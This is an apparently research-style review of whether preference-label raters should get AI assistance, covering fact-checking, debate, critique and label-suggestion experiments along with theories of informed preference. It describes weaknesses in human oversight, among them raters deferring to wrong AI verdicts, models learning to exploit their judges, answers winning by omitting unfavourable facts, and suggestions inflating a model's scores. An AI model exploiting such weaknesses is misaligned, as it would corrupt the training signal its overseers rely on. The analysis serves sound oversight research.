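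When labels are meant to measure people's own preferences, disagreement among raters is part of the information. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a funny wedding toast to a sentimental one, the adviser agrees with them, and 30% of the other raters switch. The funny toast now gets 72%. It would have won anyway, so the change doesn't affect the result of a majority vote. But a reward model trained on these labels will learn a larger lead for the funny toast, and will treat sentimental toasts as much less welcome than they are.

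The objection that AI help reduces variety in raters' judgments has less force for developers who already discard disagreement. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, reward models usually learn to predict the majority label, and developers often remove or play down items on which raters disagree. Giving raters different AI advisers would preserve some variety, but probably less than one might hope, because the nine models Kohli tested made many of the same mistakes.

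### What unaided raters reward

The main argument for assistance is that raters can only reward what they notice. As AI answers become longer and more technical, raters can check less of them in the time they have. They then tend to choose answers that look right, and training on those choices teaches the model to produce more of them. Shi and colleagues cite this problem as a reason to look for ways to combine human and AI judgment.

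One argument for giving raters AI assistance is that a preference label should measure correctness, or at least a preference that doesn't rest on a false belief. If a thirty-page research summary contains an invented statistic on page nineteen, a rater with ten minutes will probably miss it, and may even prefer the summary because the figure is so precise. An AI critic could point to the page, and the rater could then look for the source. This argument doesn't apply to choosing between two wedding toasts, which raters can read in full and judge for themselves.

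It also assumes that the help is easier to check than the answer, which is true of a page number but not of a long argument that the whole summary is unreliable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, supports showing raters AI critiques but warns that they might always defer to a tool that "spoon-feeds" them an answer with a persuasive explanation. The developer would then lose the benefit of human involvement. Asking raters to commit to a choice before they see any advice might reduce this risk.

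A developer could also leave raters unaided and interpret their labels differently. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what the person believed about the AI's behaviour when giving feedback. If a rater who chose answer A for the ibuprofen question believed it was safe, the label is evidence that the rater likes short answers that seem safe, not that they are willing to risk kidney damage. The method would let a developer learn something about informed preferences without an adviser, but it depends on a good model of what raters believe. If the developer guesses those beliefs wrongly, it may replace the rater's view with its own.

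### Choosing with the facts

A second argument for assistance is that people have more reason to stand by a choice if they knew the facts when they made it. A rater who learned about the kidney risk after choosing answer A would probably want to change the label. The label the rater would stand by seems a better guide for training, so on this view labels should measure informed preference.

Philosophers have developed this idea as a theory of what is good for a person. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. John Harsanyi's version, which Fumagalli (2025) quotes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, appeals to what people would prefer if they "had all the relevant factual information" and were in the best state of mind for a rational choice. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what they would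 want their actual self to want, in their actual circumstances, if they were fully informed and reasoned without error, as Shemmer (2011) explains in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*.

Railton's extra step deals with the problem that learning changes people. Shemmer imagines a labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems and wants to tackle a hard mathematical problem. That desire is weak evidence of what would be good for the labourer. The same problem can arise with preference labels. A rater who studied pharmacology for a year might find answer B's explanation tedious, but its readers haven't studied pharmacology. The developer should want to know which answer an informed person would choose for someone in the user's position, not which answer an expert would enjoy reading.

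These theories don't settle what a label should measure, because they are about a person's own good, and raters usually judge answers meant for someone else. Connie Rosati and David Sobel also object that the full information these theories require is impossible even in principle, because a person would have to know how each event feels from the standpoint of very different lives, and some of those standpoints exclude one another. Rosati also holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of Rosati's work. A fully informed self could be so different that the actual person would see no reason to listen to it.

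Fumagalli agrees that the ideal of complete information is untenable and defends a more modest one, in which an informed preference rests on accurate information and careful judgment. Both come in degrees, and how much information is enough can vary with the choice. Critics such as Robert Sugden reply that this assumes an "inner rational agent", a hidden self with consistent preferences. Fumagalli answers that no such self is needed, and points to a test developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Their test counts one option as clearly better for a person if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If the person's choice changes with the circumstances, it is unclear which option is better, unless one of the choices was a demonstrable mistake. A choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information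 available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently.

When a rater's preference changes with help, it would be useful to test whether the help corrected a false belief. Suppose a rater picks answer A without help and answer B with it. If the rater first believed that ibuprofen never interacts with lisinopril, and the help corrected that belief, the first choice was a mistake and B is the better label. If the help only called answer A "curt", it corrected no false belief, and the developer should treat the preference as unclear. To apply the test, the developer would need both choices and a record of the help given.

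Informed preferences also have to be reasonably consistent. If a rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three labels. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI that copied such choices would imitate the person's mistake instead of serving their interests. A rating tool could show the rater the cycle and prompt them to reconsider, without suggesting which choice to change. This help would be fairly safe, since the rater can see the problem at once.

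### Who selects the facts

Someone has to decide what to tell raters, and that choice can sway their judgments. A tool that mentions only the kidney risk will steer them towards answer B, while one that mentions only that an occasional dose is usually fine will make answer A look better, even though both facts are true. An all-knowing judge would not have this problem, because they would know every fact, but a real rater can read only a few sentences, and Fumagalli's more modest standard doesn't determine which facts to include.

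*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) raises the same concern about AI critiques of scientific papers. It reports a small trial in which four people rated a submission using the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One submission proves little, and the narrower range could reflect better information or the loss of independent views. One reviewer who consulted the manuscript warned that the critique might be biased or insufficiently checked. When the AI examined its own critique, it found no faults and gave it an 8.

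This objection is serious, but it also applies to a ban on AI assistance. An unaided rater who knows nothing about lisinopril learns about the risk only if one of the answers mentions it. The models that wrote the answers have then selected the facts the rater sees, and a model can win by leaving out whatever would count against its answer. An independent source of facts, such as web search, could reduce that advantage, although a search engine also selects what people see.

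Shemmer offers a partial test for acceptable advice in discussing what a fully informed self could tell the actual person. The person must in principle be able to reasonably accept the advice, if only because someone they have good reason to trust could see its justification. A statement about kidney risk with a link to a drug reference passes, but "B is better, 90% confident" fails if nobody can explain where the figure comes from. The test rules out unexplained verdicts but not selective facts, so developers should also have people check what the tool tends to leave out. The concern matters for all three targets, but most for informed preference, because with a tax return, for example, the developer can at least compare the labels with the correct total.

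### Hidden help under a ban

The most practical argument for permitting AI help is that an unenforceable ban leaves hidden help in the data. If raters could disclose it without losing pay, the developer could at least separate the assisted labels from the rest.

This argument applies to any target, but it relies on the assumption that permission makes raters more honest without making them use AI much more. Suppose that 15.9% of raters use AI under a ban, the rate that remained in the field test by Veselovsky and colleagues, and that permission raises use to 50%. More than 68% of those users would have to declare it for undeclared use to be less common than under the ban. Most of the likely ChatGPT users in that research did not admit using it. Raters might be much more honest under a rule that permitted declared use, but a developer shouldn't take that for granted.

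Permitting AI assistance also reduces the supply of unassisted labels. In this example, about 84% of labels are truly unassisted under the ban, compared with 50% under permission. That may be acceptable for the tax return, where an assisted label can be at least as good as an unassisted one. For the wedding toast, a label that the rater discloses as a chatbot's choice does not measure the rater's taste, so the developer would have to pay another rater.

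Secret AI help does the most harm on tasks where the case for a ban is strongest. When raters secretly use AI to judge the tax return, their labels may well be right, and the main harm is that their votes become less independent. On the wedding toast, every AI verdict that changes a rater's choice makes the measurement worse. A developer who needs people's own preferences might therefore do better with a ban that covers fewer raters but is easier to enforce, for example by having a small group work in a supervised room without their phones.

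## Experiments on judgments that can be checked

To find out whether AI help makes raters better or worse, researchers need right answers to compare the raters' judgments with, so most experiments use tasks such as checking facts or finding bugs in code. Google DeepMind's researchers chose fact-checking partly for this reason. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) described factual truth as "arguably more objective than preference or quality judgments".

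### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and asked people on Prolific to research whether each sentence was accurate.

Three people with special training in fact-checking rated each sentence, and the researchers took the majority verdict as the correct answer. They dropped any sentence that at least one of the three thought did not need checking. They also reviewed some of the remaining labels by hand and found them very accurate. Still, some answers marked wrong may be correct, because the panel itself may have made mistakes. This hardly matters for a gap of ten percentage points, but it could matter for a gap of one or two.

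The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, that the team had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they meant for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and used its most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict, so when the runs split almost evenly, its confidence was just above 50%.

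The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority. But the human majority did better on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, getting 71.3% right compared with the AI's 60.5%. On the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92% of the time and the majority about 82% (calculated from the figures above). When the researchers used the human verdicts for the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

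That is about 30 more correct sentences than the AI got alone. The gain may be slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off after comparing different cut-offs on the same sentences.

### Nine kinds of help

The second wave tested whether the AI could help people with sentences on which it did worse than they did. The researchers compared ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help. Another saw only the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results plus quotations the AI had selected, which the paper calls evidence. Six groups saw different combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of two AI outputs, one with arguments that the sentence was accurate and the other with arguments that it was not. All the assisted groups read warnings that the AI could be wrong.

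The table shows how often individual raters were right on the 280 uncertain sentences, split by whether the AI's verdict was right. "Gain" and "loss" mean statistically significant differences from the group without help.

| Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% (gain) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
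| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | Gain | No significant change |
| Verdict alone | Gain | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Gain | Loss |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (gain) | Loss |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (gain) | Loss |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change |

Evidence with search results was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. The paper gives two figures for the group without help, 69.3% in a chart and 67.3% in the statistical appendix. The lower figure fits the table. This group was right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong, and since the AI was right on 60.5% of all sentences, the weighted average is about 67%. The gain was therefore probably six points rather than four.

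Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict did best when the AI was right, yet their overall accuracy was only 69.8%. This implies that they were right about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 61.5% for people who had no help, which offset most of their gain from the cases where the AI was right. Quotations may have avoided this problem because they gave raters the AI's research but left the conclusion to them. Jain and colleagues point out that the AI can draw the wrong conclusion from good sources, in which case its evidence is still useful.

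The result for evidence is promising but not very secure. Its p-value was 0.023, but it was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If no kind of help had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the nine would have a p-value this low by chance about one time in five. The contrast between a verdict alone and a verdict with a confidence figure is weaker still. The verdict alone also lowered accuracy when it was wrong, and the smallest p-value among the kinds of help without a significant loss was just above the usual 0.05 limit.

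A separate test also weakens the case a little. The researchers offered to double some raters' pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. With this bonus, raters who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time and unassisted raters 68.9%, which is not a significant difference. The bonus apparently made people work harder, and it helped unassisted raters on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but it did not stop people from following wrong verdicts that came with reasoning.

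All nine kinds of help also made raters slower. Raters took the longest when they were given only search results, perhaps because they had to find the useful passages themselves.

### Practice and the 91.3% figure

The paper's best result is 91.3% accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, which the researchers got by giving the 280 uncertain ones to people who saw evidence. They compare this with 89.3% for people without help. But the unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, and the assisted ones came from an extra round after the second wave. That round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had probably had more practice.

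Practice made a large difference. In a last wave, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% in the second wave. (The improvement in majority verdicts is less clear, because the paper gives both 80.6% and 84.7% for the first wave.)

The last wave allows a fairer comparison because the assisted and unassisted ratings came from the same period. Combining the AI with unassisted people gave 90.3% accuracy, and combining it with people who saw evidence gave 90.5%, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918. Evidence may have contributed more in the extra round, when raters had less experience, but the two-point gap between 89.3% and 91.3% mixes its effect with that of practice. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could be another reason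 for the high accuracy in that round.

The finding that people and the AI do better together is more secure, because both combinations in the last wave beat the AI's 87.7% with new human ratings and the same 62% cut-off. However, showing people the AI's work first no longer helped.

The fullest form of help, which showed evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence figure, reduced practised raters' accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The same help without the confidence figure did not reduce it significantly. Across the full set, where the AI was usually right, assisted raters were more accurate than unassisted ones but less accurate than the AI alone, so a developer would get the most accurate labels by using the AI's verdicts without raters.

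### Whether people and AI together beat both

DeepMind's combined result is unusual. A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, cited by Jain and colleagues, found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. Such teams were more likely to do better than both when people alone outperformed the AI, or when the AI handled only part of a task. Giving people the items the AI is least certain about artificially creates the first condition, even if the AI is better on average.

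Newer studies tried to repeat this success on more varied tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on subjects from expert science to spotting deception, with GPT-5-mini as the AI. After one set was excluded because it was too easy for the AI, the AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. Giving people the questions on which the AI seemed less reliable raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

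The researchers then gave raters help with the questions the AI was least sure about. When raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but by only 5.3 points, which was not significant, where the AI was wrong. The help mostly led raters to accept good suggestions and did little to help them catch bad ones.

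Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each question into smaller ones and ask people to answer the parts it was unsure about. This improved accuracy by 25 points on reading comprehension, 18 on very hard exam questions and 10 on factual research, though each figure comes from about thirty questions at most. It did not improve deception detection. The smaller questions were about the subject of a conversation, but the raters needed to judge whether the AI in it was being deceptive. Breaking up a preference task could fail in the same way. Raters might check every claim in two answers about ibuprofen and never consider which answer would be more useful to the person asking.

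In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published a larger follow-up with 3,957 questions. The human majority was right on 62.5% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but not always on the same questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right on 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 ways of setting up this choice, mostly using how confident the AI and the people were. On average, even the best rule for each setup was slightly worse than always using the better of the two.

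AI help made raters less accurate on questions the AI got wrong. In one condition, raters saw up to three answers from Claude in random order, without being told which one Claude had rated most likely. On questions where Claude's own answer was wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. The right answer was often on the list. When Claude's first choice was wrong but another listed answer was right, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying, and 16% of the time when they had to say which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

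The effect of the help depended heavily on the type of task. Both kinds of help that Shi and colleagues tested improved accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. But on a set of factual questions, Claude's list of answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Claude had no search engine when it wrote that list, and people may have chosen from it instead of looking up the answer.

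These comparisons are less reliable than those in DeepMind's second wave. The researchers collected assisted and unassisted ratings in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some unassisted panels also had more than twice as many votes per question as the assisted ones. Larger panels are usually more accurate, so this made the assistance look worse until the researchers removed the extra votes.

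### Critiques of AI answers

In 2022, before any of these studies, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to help raters by pointing out flaws in summaries. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of annotated errors for research on human oversight, reports that people who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than they did without help. Finding more flaws is useful to raters, but it does not show that they would choose the better of two summaries more often. A critique could list six trivial flaws in one summary and miss a serious one in the other.

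Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with the CriticGPT model. Jain and colleagues note that reviewers and CriticGPT together did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also mention a trade-off that McAleese and colleagues described, in which a critic that finds more real problems also reports more false ones. A more thorough critic might be worse for a rater who cannot tell the two apart.

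Jain and colleagues give one reason to involve people even if the critic alone does as well as the team. A model in training can learn to exploit the weaknesses of whatever judges it, and AI and human judges have different weaknesses. A team may therefore be harder to fool than either judge alone, even if it scores no better on an ordinary test.

People can sometimes judge an answer that they could not have produced. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment with mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, answered 46.1% of them correctly, and people answering the questions themselves did worse. But people who critiqued the model's answers were right 53.1% of the time, and after a further round of critique they reached 56.3%. The result supports asking raters to evaluate answers beyond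 their own ability. However, the model was far weaker than the models whose answers raters compare today, and a stronger model's mistakes are likely to be harder to see.

Someone who uses AI critiques also has to notice when the critic is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that was not there, and 40% of those where it missed something that was. An omission gives the reader nothing to check, as would be the case if a critique of the two ibuprofen answers never mentioned the kidneys.

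The experts usually kept their own ratings, revising 21% of them where the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct. This protected them from some bad advice, but they must also have ignored some good advice. Raters who have already committed to an answer may do the same, so asking for an unassisted judgment first could replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

### Debates before human judges

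In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a human rater decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly.

Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. In experiments from 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Later experiments went better when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues used this design in 2024 and found that debates between stronger AI models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. In a study with AI judges, debate did not consistently beat letting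 the judge answer directly when the debaters had no extra information.

Preference raters are somewhere in between. They can read both answers in full, but when the question is about ibuprofen, they have not read the medical references behind the answers, so a debater could tell them something new. If the answers are wedding toasts, the debaters would have no hidden facts to reveal.

Two recent studies tested whether debate can correct false beliefs that people already hold. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single AI argued for one side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, those who heard the single AI became more confident in their mistake than those who heard a debate.

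Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five conditions and asked them about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true statement and a false one, then saw two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about them and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single AI advocate.

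This improvement is real but easy to overstate. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing between two statements would give, so self-doubt alone would have moved its members towards 50%, and they ended less than eight points above it. The comparison also does not show that debate is better than an ordinary assistant, because the single advocate had to defend the false statement about half the time, whereas DeepMind's fact-checker was wrong about one time in eight. Debate looks most useful when a rater has good reason to think the adviser may be trying to mislead them.

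In DeepMind's own test of debate, by contrast, raters who saw two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts did no better than people without help, whether the AI's usual verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the raters may have ignored the material because it was twice as long as any other kind of help. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides, and the debate had only one round.

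Carro and colleagues also tried combining people's judgments. A vote among people who had each seen a debate was right 62.5% of the time, up from 43.1% before the debate, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. If this holds for other tasks, a developer who uses debates would get equally accurate judgments by collecting separate votes, which is also cheaper than bringing raters together.

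### Correcting suggested labels

In many projects, an AI labels each item first and a person corrects it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 2,784 Prolific participants do this job. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions taken from company reports. Beside each table was a figure supposedly found by an AI, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors.

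The researchers randomly varied three things. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong.

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Surprisingly, three wrong answers in a row did not make people noticeably more careful, although a longer series might have. People who had to do the extra work of supplying the right figure rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones, and on balance their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared in an analysis that adjusted for participants'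 characteristics and the time they spent.

A rating tool could create the same problem by accident. If raters can accept an AI's suggested preference with one click but must write a justification to reject it, some will accept suggestions they disagree with. Asking for a justification in both cases, or in neither, would remove this incentive.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another difference between the groups may explain the results.

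Sceptics do not always make better raters. More than half of the suggestions that counted in this experiment were wrong, which favoured raters who tended to reject them. Suppose a sceptic rejects 75% of wrong suggestions and 30% of correct ones, while a more trusting rater rejects 60% and 15%. With the mix of suggestions in this experiment, the sceptic would be right 73% of the time and the trusting rater 71%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the sceptic would be right 70.5% of the time and the trusting rater 82.5%. The sceptic would still catch more of the AI's errors, which is valuable if those errors do serious harm, but would also reject twice as many correct suggestions.

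Whether people caught a mistake depended mainly on what they understood. They caught 82% of mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the accounting rules. A preference rater might likewise notice that a chatbot has misquoted answer A, but miss that it is wrong about how ibuprofen affects the kidneys.

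Beck and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that worked without suggestions. Their results show which people accept wrong suggestions and under what conditions, but not how many of those people would have made the same mistake alone.

### From facts to preferences

Showing inexperienced raters quotations from sources, without a verdict, has worked best in these experiments, although much of the evidence comes from one wave of one study. Experienced raters gained nothing from the quotations. Verdicts with reasoning can bring weak raters closer to the AI's level, but mainly by getting them to agree with it. Debate has helped people who started with false beliefs, and critiques have helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

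The more a preference rests on facts, the more these findings apply to preference labels. For the ibuprofen question, DeepMind's results suggest that showing new raters a quotation from a drug reference would be safer than telling them that B is better and why. The results do not show how much weight raters should give to the kidney risk.

Jain and colleagues could also detect over-reliance only because they knew which verdicts were wrong. A panel of three trained judges supplied DeepMind's right answers, but a similar panel judging a wedding toast would only add three more personal preferences.

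A developer could still test the factual part of a preference project directly by adding pairs in which the two answers are equally clear and polite but one gives a dangerous dose. Raters with and without AI help would judge the same pairs, and the help would be wrong about the dose in some of them. If assisted raters chose the dangerous answer in those pairs more often than unassisted raters did, the developer would have found over-reliance among its own raters, on the kind of answers they judge. It would have to repeat the test as the raters gained experience, since help that improved the judgments of DeepMind's raters in one wave did not improve them in a later one.

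## Experiments on judgments with no single right answer

Researchers can't learn much from planted errors when people choose between two wedding toasts, because neither toast is a wrong answer. They can still test whether people choose differently when an AI advises them, but no published experiment seems to have done this directly for preference labels. The best evidence comes from related tasks where people labelled conversations, wrote down their opinions or explained choices they had just made.

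### Labelling conversations about the pandemic

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people who label conversations. They recruited 410 people on Prolific, who produced more than 7,000 annotations. They preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Most of the material came from New York, where small groups of residents met in 2022 to talk about the pandemic and their vaccination decisions. Community workers then drew up 20 labels for what people mentioned, such as mistrust of the vaccine, stress or the influence of an employer. Each rater read about 20 excerpts and ticked every label that applied. Reasonable people can disagree about such labels, and when 15 people labelled the same excerpts in a preliminary exercise, their agreement was low to medium.

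The researchers made four versions of the rating page:

- The control group saw only the excerpt and the 20 labels.
- One assisted group also saw the words "Suggested tags:" and a list of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen.
- Another saw the same list after the words "Suggested tags from AI:".
- For the last group, the page highlighted GPT-4's labels among the options.

Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts on each version of the page, and nobody saw more than one version.

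### How far the labels moved

Schroeder and colleagues counted a label as the crowd's if at least three of the five raters ticked it. They calculated what share of GPT-4's labels the crowd had also given. The table shows this share and the results under stricter counting rules.

| Raters who had to tick the label | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
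| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the page that highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, and it measures full agreement only on the labels GPT-4 had chosen. Suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 had a smaller but still large effect, with an overlap of 65% under the three-rater rule.

Raters adopted most of the suggestions but did not rate them very highly. The average rating was 1.24 on a scale where 1 meant "somewhat" and 2 meant "overall" helpful or accurate.

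Changes of this size can alter a study's conclusions. Unassisted raters found only 4 excerpts in which someone based their vaccination decision on data, making data the rarest of the three personal motives on the list. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, raters found 19, as many as for the wish to get back to normal. A health department would draw very different conclusions from the two sets of labels about how much evidence matters to residents.

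The suggestions did not save time. Raters averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help, 66 seconds when the page highlighted labels and about 78 seconds when it listed them. Assisted raters also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the difference. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), however, explanations from a model at least halved the time people needed to label moral arguments about vaccines.

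In the New York experiment, raters who saw suggestions felt more confident and said they understood the task better. But their performance did not differ significantly on simple comprehension questions, which raters across all groups failed 11.6% of the time. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a rater's confidence as a sign that the AI help improved the label.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, found a similar pattern among expert annotators, a group that Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge might be harder to sway than crowd workers. The experts' agreement with a model, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

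### Agreement without better judgment

A quality check based on agreement would have favoured the assisted labels, but shared advice raises agreement whether or not the advice is right. Suppose each of five raters would tick a label 40% of the time, and a suggestion raises this to 75%. All five would tick it 1% of the time without the suggestion and 24% with it.

Asking the same rater twice has this weakness too. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024), raters scored translations in which an AI had marked possible errors. They agreed more with one another and with their own earlier scores. The paper attributes part of this to the marks, which directed everyone's attention to the same places.

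A defender of AI help could reply that the suggestions taught the raters their task. Twenty labels are a lot to keep in mind, and a suggestion can explain a label or remind a rater of it. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that infers facts about speakers from what they say, a model identified a clue that annotators had missed: "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. Unassisted raters in the New York experiment may have overlooked some of the 15 extra excerpts about data in the same way.

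This reply may be partly right, but the experiment gives it little support. Raters did no better on the questions that tested their understanding, although those questions were easy and left little room for improvement. GPT-4 also seems to have applied some labels differently from people. Its use of "health education and support" matched the unassisted crowd's very poorly, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may have been using a different concept. Raters who learned that label from GPT-4 would have learned to apply it as GPT-4 did. Comparing their work with that of the community workers who wrote the labels would be a better test of whether they had learned the task. Another would be to remove the suggestions and see whether the raters still labelled new excerpts the same way.

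A developer can teach raters what to look for without telling them what to choose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* reports that training people, showing them extra information and rewording the question can all change the preferences they express, though none is meant to change what they want. A developer who wants raters to reward caution about drug interactions could show them a few worked examples before they start rating. A suggestion on every item might teach the same lesson, but it would also show raters the model's judgment of each pair.

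### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

A model can look much better than it is when developers test it on labels that people made with its help. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are also in the human reference set and the share of the reference labels that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the unassisted crowd and 0.79 against the crowd that had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the raters had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's largest gain was on "health education and support", from 0.20 to 0.76.

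Schroeder and colleagues note that nobody would recommend testing a model on labels it had influenced. They expect it to happen anyway, because many new systems ask people to review and approve a model's output, and someone may later use the approved output as a reference.

The same could happen with an AI judge that chooses between two answers. Suppose the judge agrees with unassisted raters on 65 of 100 pairs. If the raters see its verdicts first and adopt them on 20 of the other 35 pairs, agreement rises to 85, and the judge appears to have improved by 20 points even though it hasn't changed.

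Taking suggestions from a different model would not fully solve this. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, higher than either model had scored against unassisted people. The two models apparently interpret the excerpts similarly, so labels made with GPT-4's help would probably raise Llama's score as well.

### Opinions that shift while people write

Many raters have to write a justification for their choice, and AI help with the writing can affect opinions, even though it seems milder than advice about which answer to choose. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an autocomplete tool biased towards one side. They were twice as likely to argue for that side as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely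 to say they agreed with it.

A study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 covered weightier issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports evidence that biased suggestions can change people's underlying attitudes on such issues.

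*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but an opinionated assistant determined which ideas they saw. Similarly, a rater whose chatbot lists three good points about answer A and none about answer B might sincerely agree with all three and never look for B's strengths. The paper calls its work "not strictly causal", and its conclusions apply mainly to assistants that take sides.

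AI-written text may still misrepresent people's views after they have edited it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 writers for their view on a political proposal, as a rating, a list of reasons and a paragraph. An AI used one of these to write its own paragraph, which the writers edited until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers, who did not know how each paragraph was produced, formed systematically different impressions of the writers from the edited AI paragraphs than from the writers' own. A developer who reads AI-polished justifications to learn why raters chose an answer could be misled in the same way, even if the raters approved the text.

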